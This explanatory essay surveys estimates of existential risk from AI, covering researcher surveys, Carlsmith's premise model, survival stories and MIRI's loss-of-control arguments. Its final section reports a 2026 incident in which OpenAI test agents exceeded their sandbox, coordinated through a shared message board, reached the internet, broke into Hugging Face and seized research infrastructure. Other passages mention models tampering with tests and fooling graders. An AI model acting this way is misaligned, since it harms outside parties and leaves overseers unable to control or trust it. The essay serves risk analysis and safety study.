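| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
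| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn an AI off. Field calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool. The opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, combines the last two statements in the table. But individuals don't divide so neatly. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both. The groups differ much less about whether AIs will try to preserve themselves than about whether people could switch them off anyway.

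Many respondents knew little about AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

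Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI fits other explanations equally well. People who worry about AI read about it and learn the terms, while people who dismiss the worry have little reason to. Theologians know more theology than most people and are more likely to believe in God, but that is no evidence that God exists. The correlation also includes safety researchers, who learn these terms at work. There were probably only seven of them, since their averages are all exact sevenths, but the whole sample was small enough that they could account for much of the correlation.

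The safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could argue the reverse, that people may worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Field didn't test which group predicts AI's behaviour better, which we would need to know to choose between the two explanations.

Field tested whether reading changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. No passage had a clear effect, but only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

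The adversarial collaboration is better evidence against unfamiliarity as a general explanation. In a survey at the end, the sceptics summarised the case for concern much as the concerned group did, including the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them. Even so, unfamiliarity more plausibly explains a busy NeurIPS author's low estimate than that of a superforecaster who has studied the arguments for 80 hours.

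People who have heard few of the arguments do seem to respond to them. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

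The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but that exaggerates the change, because people had to choose from seven ranges. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

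Before the talk, familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates, unlike in Field's survey. But the attendees had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about extinction, so their starting average of about 50% is weak evidence of what other people think. Only about half of the 180 or so attendees completed both surveys. They answered the second one right after hearing a speaker argue for a high figure, which may have put some pressure on them even though the survey was anonymous, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. There was also no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares take the fact that people also became more confident as a sign of genuine updating, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident of something false.

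### Speed of change and standards of proof

Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that the last few per cent of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would be slow to adopt what worked in the laboratory.

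Participants also estimated when AI might cause any of several severe outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The table shows group medians, which may not add up to 100%.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

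Over the thousand years, then, the sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of this convergence came from counting a broader set of outcomes. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the broader set by the same date was less than five times theirs. In percentage points, the gap before 2100 still grew, from 20 to 27. The groups' estimates come close only over a period long enough to include the risks that the sceptics see in later centuries, about which nobody can know much.

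The two groups were furthest apart on whether AI itself would cause extinction. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that it would do so intentionally by 2100, and the sceptics 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics often argued that it would be very hard to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap, because the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity were still 32% and 1%.

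Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to beliefs that extend beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that this may not be a difference in temperament, because predicting a break with all precedent requires a longer argument than predicting continuity. The project measured the two groups' forecasts, but the link to these broader beliefs is an interpretation of what participants wrote.

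Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute reaches a similar conclusion from reading and conversation in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He thinks informed people differ mainly because they sincerely hold different assumptions and need different amounts of evidence to be convinced. He compares the dispute to early climate science. At the start of the twentieth century, Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the planet because each trusted a different simplified model. Researchers began to develop satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s, and consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence still relies on simplified models, which may be harder to improve on because nobody can predict what a far more intelligent system would do.

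Nielsen gives the example of an email exchange with an acquaintance he respects. Nielsen suspects that science will uncover some cheap way to destroy civilisation, and the acquaintance thinks this extremely unlikely. Neither could prove their case, and Nielsen attributes the difference to their professional backgrounds. He also thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that machines would escape control, though that is only one of the dangers. His explanation fits the results of the adversarial collaboration well, but he didn't test it.

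### Whose judgement people trust

Participants in the collaboration also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The best question for bringing opponents together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower her estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point.

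Arithmetic partly explains this. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so someone at 0.1% can't think she has more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%. Most of the expected convergence therefore came from the possibility that nothing alarming would happen and the concerned group would lower its estimates.

Participants expected impressive feats by AI to matter even less. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave only 10%. Neither group expected a success to change its view of catastrophe much. AI has since solved problems that had been open for decades. Based on the participants' answers, this alone should have left the two groups about as far apart as before.

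The most informative event for each group was a change of mind by people it already trusted. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the researchers' change of mind would not have changed their own estimates.

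This could be social pressure, but it could also be sensible deference, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think deference is more likely but admit that they couldn't separate the two. Comparing what people say in private with what they say in front of colleagues might help to separate them.

Trust in institutions probably matters too, though the project didn't measure it directly. The sceptics expected people to build in safeguards and deal with dangers as they appeared. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, either because people had agreed to hold it back or for reasons such as cost. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Three participants became less worried after seeing governments and the public react, which suggests that such expectations can affect P(doom) considerably.

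### Incentives

Nielsen considers it too glib when sceptics say that worried researchers want attention or donations, or when worried researchers say that sceptics want to get rich from AI. Many of the people who warn about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and sceptics have a much stronger interest in staying alive than in making money.

His point about sceptics is weaker than it sounds, because an engineer who leaves an AI company loses her whole salary but hardly changes the probability of extinction. Her wish to stay alive therefore gives her little reason to leave, or to look hard at the arguments for leaving. Nielsen also describes a subtler influence. He expects AI to do mostly good in the near future, so people who worry about it will keep seeming wrong, while those who side with the optimists gain money and status. He thinks alignment researchers at AI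 companies are also susceptible, because they are well paid for enjoyable work that their friends consider important.

None of the three studies measured the effect of incentives. In Field's table, industry staff were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, a possible sign of commercial interest. But they were also the least inclined to agree that safety work often wastes time, which is hard to explain by commercial interest, and there were only about 14 of them. A proper test would follow the same people as they joined and left AI companies to see whether their estimates changed with their jobs.

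## Building an estimate by multiplying premises

If one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.12%, they may disagree about one step leading to it or about every step, and the totals don't show which. Some authors therefore divide the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. A reader who disagrees with the result can then identify which estimates to change.

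### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known calculation of this kind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

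| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
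| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives incentives only 80% because groups of specialised programs might handle most tasks without any of them planning like an agent. He is least sure about the difficulty of alignment. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before release. The other 40% is for the step from $1 trillion of damage to the end of human control, which is a large one. $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

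He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't satisfy every premise, such as one caused by a system built out of curiosity. He leaves out misuse altogether. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition lowers the estimate and may give people a false sense of security unless the author also gives a broader one.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. In a later essay, he explains that he had come to doubt what the 5% implied. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of existing by 2070, so a 5% risk overall meant a risk of about 8% if they did exist (5 divided by 65). He was predicting that he would see machines better than any human at science and strategy and be 92% sure that humanity would be fine, but he expected to be much more frightened than that.

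Some increase in worry would have been reasonable. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten would kill you, so your chance of dying is 8% now and will be 10% if you pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign. You can reasonably predict that rise, but predicting a jump to 50% would be far out of line with your present 8%.

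People who expect to be more afraid later should raise their estimate now only if that fear will be better informed than their current view. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will panic on board, but that is no reason to raise her estimate of a crash. Carlsmith accepts this but trusts his future self, who will have seen far more of the technology. That is a good reason to distrust his 5% estimate, but not a way to work out a new one. His 2022 note gives a new total without new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about.

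### Changing the inputs

The two premises at 40% have the most room to rise. Raising both to 60% and leaving the other four unchanged increases the total from 5.1% to 11.6%. With both at 80%, the total is 20.6%, and with both at 20%, it is 1.3%. Raising the last premise from 95% to certainty adds less than a third of a percentage point.

Carlsmith's estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for all the premises, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used the same six premises and got 30% (0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95). He gave the first and last premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith. His other four figures are higher, though none is more than double Carlsmith's, and his total is almost six times as high.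 A large gap between two totals can therefore come from several moderate disagreements in the same direction.

### Steps that depend on each other

People often estimate the probability of each step separately and then multiply, as if the steps were independent. Suppose humanity has four safeguards against a dangerous AI, and we think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each safeguard's overall chance of failing is therefore 50%, and treating the four as independent gives a 6.25% chance that they all fail.

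The correct answer is about 21%, more than three times the figure we got by treating the safeguards as independent. If AI is hard to control, all four safeguards fail 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it is easy, they almost never all fail. Averaging the two cases gives 21%. Conditional probabilities avoid the mistake because they account for each failure being evidence that AI is hard to control and that the next safeguard will fail too. Given that the earlier safeguards have failed, the four probabilities of failure are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%.

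Dependence can also reduce the risk. If an AI escaped its developers' control and wrecked a city, governments would be more likely to ban anything stronger, so the failure of one safeguard would make another more likely to work. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, but he admits it is hard to fully imagine that they all are.

### Four survival stories

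*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

AI might never become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe because the science is too difficult, which they call a technical plateau. They doubt this partly because the danger may not require superintelligence. Millions of AIs no smarter than people could be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. Or humanity might ban the research, which they call a cultural plateau. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, although any country could gain an advantage by breaking it.

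In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI does arrive, but its goals might keep it from destroying us. The difficulty is that humans and AI may compete for the same resources, and humans will be trying to control the AI. In the last story, oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity. But more powerful systems require more reliable detection, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

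The probability of destruction is the probability that all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate it for several imaginary people, each of whom estimates how likely every story is to succeed if the previous ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
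| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and put that person's estimate at 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32% (0.75⁴). Their totals cover the next few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. By "destroyed" they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AI that governs humanity but leaves individuals free to run their own lives.

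Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that optimists must be very confident in particular stories to put it lower. If the chance of a plateau is 80%, for instance, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%. But two safeguards provide a 75% chance if each works half the time. Someone who gave all four stories a 53% chance would already be below 5%, without much confidence in any of them. The argument is more effective against people whose P(doom) is tiny. Getting down to 0.01% requires giving every story about a 90% chance, even assuming the others have failed.

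The stories can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city, so nobody demands a ban. Ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Successful oversight in 2030 made a cultural plateau less likely. They suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Anyone filling in the table should allow for this interaction when estimating the chance of a ban.

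### Three public calculations

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, showed how he calculated his P(doom) in two posts. Robins (2025), *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, appeared in June 2025. Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, followed fourteen months later with a figure six times as high. Both posts use the "Doom Train", podcaster Liron Shapira's list of eleven claims. Each claim is a stop where passengers can get off if they have a reason to think catastrophe won't happen. The table gives the probability that each main claim is true.

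| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| Researchers can align superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
| Aligned superintelligence brings peace | 80% | 80% |

Robins gave three other claims a 1% probability both times, including the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. He became more hopeful about one claim, that people would get a warning before a disaster. He thought this was more likely because AI systems had caused alarming but limited incidents, and companies and officials had responded.

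His figures for 2026 combine to 42.22%, which seems to come from two kinds of future. In the first, AGI is misaligned and expansionist, which has a 51% chance if AGI arrives (0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80). Multiplying that by the 95% chance of AGI, the 70% chance that nobody stops it and the small allowances for the other claims gives about 33%. In the second, which covers the other 49%, AGI is harmless or on our side, but humanity still fails to get peace one time in five. This adds about 9% (0.95 × 0.49 × 0.20).

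The same approach gave 30.63% in 2025, which Robins thought far too high. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried too. Together these factors multiply to 0.09, which reduced the estimate to 2.76%. He called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another, multiplies the *odds* rather than the probability. Multiplying the probability by 0.09 would bring even someone certain of doom down to 9%, as a commenter more or less pointed out at the time. Applying the same factors to the odds would have given 3.8%.

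Robins revised the post within two weeks. An Anthropic paper on misaligned AI agents had persuaded him that AI was less likely to be harmless by default, and his total rose to 3.38%. He then went on Shapira's podcast and raised it to 8% by the end, largely because he gave less weight to the calm of AI insiders. Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, told listeners that Robins's stops were not precise enough to treat as independent events and multiply. He suspected that a proper model would have 11,000 stops instead of 11.

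In 2026 Robins dropped two of the three discounts. By then many insiders had publicly warned of catastrophe, and he no longer thought that failed prophecies by cranks and zealots were a good guide to warnings from leading scientists. He kept the discount based on superforecasters but used a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to their 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%, which comes to 17.42%.

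If Robins had used the new method on his original 30.63%, he would have got 12.8%. So about ten of the nearly fifteen percentage points between the two posts come from a change in how he treats other people's opinions, and fewer than five from changes in his views about AI. He says that most of the increase came from the method and that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given him 9.1%, and 40% would have given him 25.7%, so the decimals in 17.42% mean very little. He also averaged estimates of two different things. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, while he also counts a permanent dictatorship as doom.

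A critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* multiplies five probabilities and reaches a much lower figure, 2.6%, without any discount for other people's views. The reviewer gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that present training methods would leave them catastrophically misaligned, and a 30% chance that better methods would also fail. The reviewer then gives a 40% chance that people don't shut the technology down after a frightening near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI could kill or disempower everyone.

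The reviewer and Robins differ most about alignment. The reviewer's two figures for it multiply to 9%, while Robins's figure is 51%. Using his 51% in the reviewer's calculation, with nothing else changed, raises the result from 2.6% to 14.7%. The 2.6% covers only the risk from misalignment. The reviewer's P(doom) also includes about 8%, roughly three times as much, for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

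### Long chains and many routes

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won. Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the Multiple Stage Fallacy, making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps. One surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning seems flawed. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

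Carlsmith lists this failure to update among the biases that might affect his own figures. Another is that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, because it feels overconfident. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will get at most 26% from six steps, 11% from ten and 1% from twenty, however likely the event is. Catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower limit on the total risk.

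As a check, Carlsmith shortened his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weakly reassuring, because he was trying to make the versions agree and was used to thinking in six steps. He replies more convincingly that a short argument can hide the steps it depends on, and that some events really do require many things to happen. People also make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story convincing and forgetting that each detail makes it less likely. Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to check whether a low figure comes from habit, but it doesn't show that the true risk is high.

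Soares objects to the structure of the calculation. According to Lifland, Soares thinks it may be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough for disaster. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of disaster overall. On this view, Carlsmith's estimate covers only one route.

Survival also has many routes, as Cappelen and colleagues' stories illustrate. A risk can be both disjunctive, with several routes to catastrophe, and conjunctive, with several safeguards that must all fail on each route. Suppose there are three separate routes, each with four safeguards that have a 50% chance of failing. Each route has a 6.25% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the chance that at least one does is 17.6%. Estimating the risk therefore requires counting the routes and safeguards and judging how far they depend on each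 other, not just calling it conjunctive or disjunctive. Listing many routes can also bias the estimate upward. A person who feels that every route deserves at least 5% will reach at least 64% after listing twenty.

### Later developers

Lifland objects that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. He thinks the more important question is whether humanity can reach a state in which *nobody* deploys a system that takes over. He points out that good board game players look for a position from which they are very likely to win, and don't just try to avoid losing on the next turn. Humanity might be in an equivalent position if the major developers had agreed to slow down and trustworthy AI helped catch anyone who built a dangerous system.

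Carlsmith's premises formally include every developer up to 2070 because they refer to "some" deployed systems, but a reader who pictures a single careful company will give probabilities that are too low. Readers can make the same mistake with the 2.6% calculation, which assumes that researchers either solve alignment or don't, when one developer might solve it and another might ignore the solution.

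Suppose the first superintelligent system has a 2.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five other companies then build their own. If each of these has a 1% chance of causing one, given that no earlier system has, the total risk is 7.4%. Most of that comes from the later systems, which a model of only the first leaves out. But the risks from later systems might be close to zero. Robins argued in 2025 that if the most powerful AI is on humanity's side, it hardly matters whether weaker ones are. A model that ends with the first system relies on an assumption of this kind, so the estimate should include a probability for that assumption too.

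Carlsmith agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems is necessary and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought estimating humanity's chance of a good future would bring in too much else, such as misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland granted this would make the project harder, but replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

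## The case for high estimates from loss of control

Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more or less expects the first superintelligent system to kill everyone, in which case later developers would not matter. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the probability of human extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. MIRI wants them to respond with a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, so the figure applies if its campaign for a ban fails.

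The argument has five premises: AI can far exceed human ability; a system that does so will pursue goals; present training methods will not reliably give it the goals its developers intended; a system that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal; and developers may get no second attempt. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* describes the expectation of ruin as a probabilistic judgement based on many lines of evidence, and adds that different observations persuade different people. A reader who doubts one premise therefore has a reason to estimate below 90%, but not necessarily far below it.

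### AI far beyond human ability

MIRI's case for the first premise starts with hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A company can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI also cites the precedent of the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and played better than any human after three days.

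MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) points out that human brains can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected our ancestors for that ability. An ability that arose by accident is unlikely to be the best possible.

An obvious objection is that an AI that thinks fast must still wait for physical processes. A trial of a drug that takes six months to work will still take six months. MIRI partly accepts this, noting that a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times faster. But it argues that a very fast AI would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are expensive. The AI would also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow quicker experiments.

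That reply leaves the speed of progress unknown, but the premise doesn't require a particular speed. AI's recent successes in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, make the premise easier to believe than it was a few years ago. But mathematicians rarely have to wait for an experiment, so progress may be slower in fields where researchers do.

### Goals without desires

In January 2025, Gowers argued to Yudkowsky that a computer doesn't want anything, and that AI would have to have wants in order to want to kill us all. Their three-hour conversation was recorded but never published. By October 2026, Gowers counted his old arguments among those that occur to everyone at first and have well-known rejoinders. He still doesn't know how worried to be, but he thinks anyone who dismisses the risk for such reasons needs to answer the rejoinders.

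*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computational complexity blog, raises the same doubt about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

MIRI replies by defining goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not the system feels anything. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but if you block its plan it finds another, and it plays at full strength against every opponent. MIRI expects companies to build AI with the same persistence because customers will pay for it. An AI that manages a large engineering project for two years has to work around late deliveries, broken machines and bad weather. A manager who tries to change the AI's goal or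 switch it off is also an obstacle to completing the project.

A better objection is that an AI could fit the definition, pursuing each task tenaciously, yet have no goal that outlasts the task. Stockfish pursues checkmate relentlessly, but it does nothing to stop you from closing the program, because that is not a move in chess. MIRI would answer that tasks will keep getting longer and broader, until handling people who might interfere is part of the task. This seems likely for some systems, but it is less clear that each will have one stable goal across everything it does.

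### What training produces

Engineers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts an enormous number of parameters until the system's outputs score well. They don't write goals into the system, and nobody can yet read the finished parameters to see what it will aim at. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that they aren't yet in a position to fail by choosing the wrong goal.

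The argument's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on the most genes, but it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, training may produce a system whose aims match the developers' wishes only in circumstances like those it was trained in.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to the book, gives a good example of the worry before arguing against it. An AI with enough power could replace people with puppets that say "you are so helpful." Developers can't have rewarded or punished the AI for doing this during training, because it never had the option.

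The essay argues that an AI takeover is plausible but that there is no basis for near-certainty. Evolution did not prepare people for condoms, yet most people still want children, and many want their own rather than a sperm donor's, so the original aim partly survived the change of circumstances. There is similar evidence from AI models. Some whose instruction training covered only answering questions in English went on to follow instructions in other languages and in programming.

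The essay's more important argument is that obedience may not have to generalize very far at any one time. Suppose developers have an AI they can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask it to build a successor they can trust with 24-month tasks, that successor builds another, and so on. Each system has to align only a slightly more capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving the problem. The essay questions whether genius is necessary and suggests that thousands of copies of an AI that can reliably do one-year research tasks might be enough.

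Readers of the essay objected that it assumes developers will already have a first AI they can trust with alignment research, which is the hard part. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A programmer can check whether an AI has tampered with the tests for its own code, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change to another AI will make it more obedient or only better at avoiding supervision. Another reader recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An argument that an alignment plan will work could fool its graders in the same way.

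How much this matters depends on whether mistakes accumulate. If each of 20 successors has a 99% chance of being as trustworthy as the one before, the last has an 82% chance of being trustworthy. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 36%. But the essay's author expects that a mostly obedient AI asked to build a more obedient one will often succeed, so early faults would shrink. Nobody has followed such a chain up to superintelligence, so neither side can be very confident about whether faults would grow or shrink.

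One reader thought the author's uncertainty was a mistake and compared it to guessing the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. The last digit must be 0 because one of the numbers multiplied is 10, but someone who hadn't noticed this might consider all ten digits equally likely. Pessimists believe they have noticed something similar about AI. The comparison is a fair warning against treating ignorance as even odds. But the point about 139! takes seconds to verify, while people who have studied the alignment argument for years still disagree about it.

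### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented recent evidence about what training produces comes from the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and had fewer safeguards than the company's products. Agents used a shared software service as a message board, got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of this activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

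The first message dates from 12 May, during training. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

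OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group.

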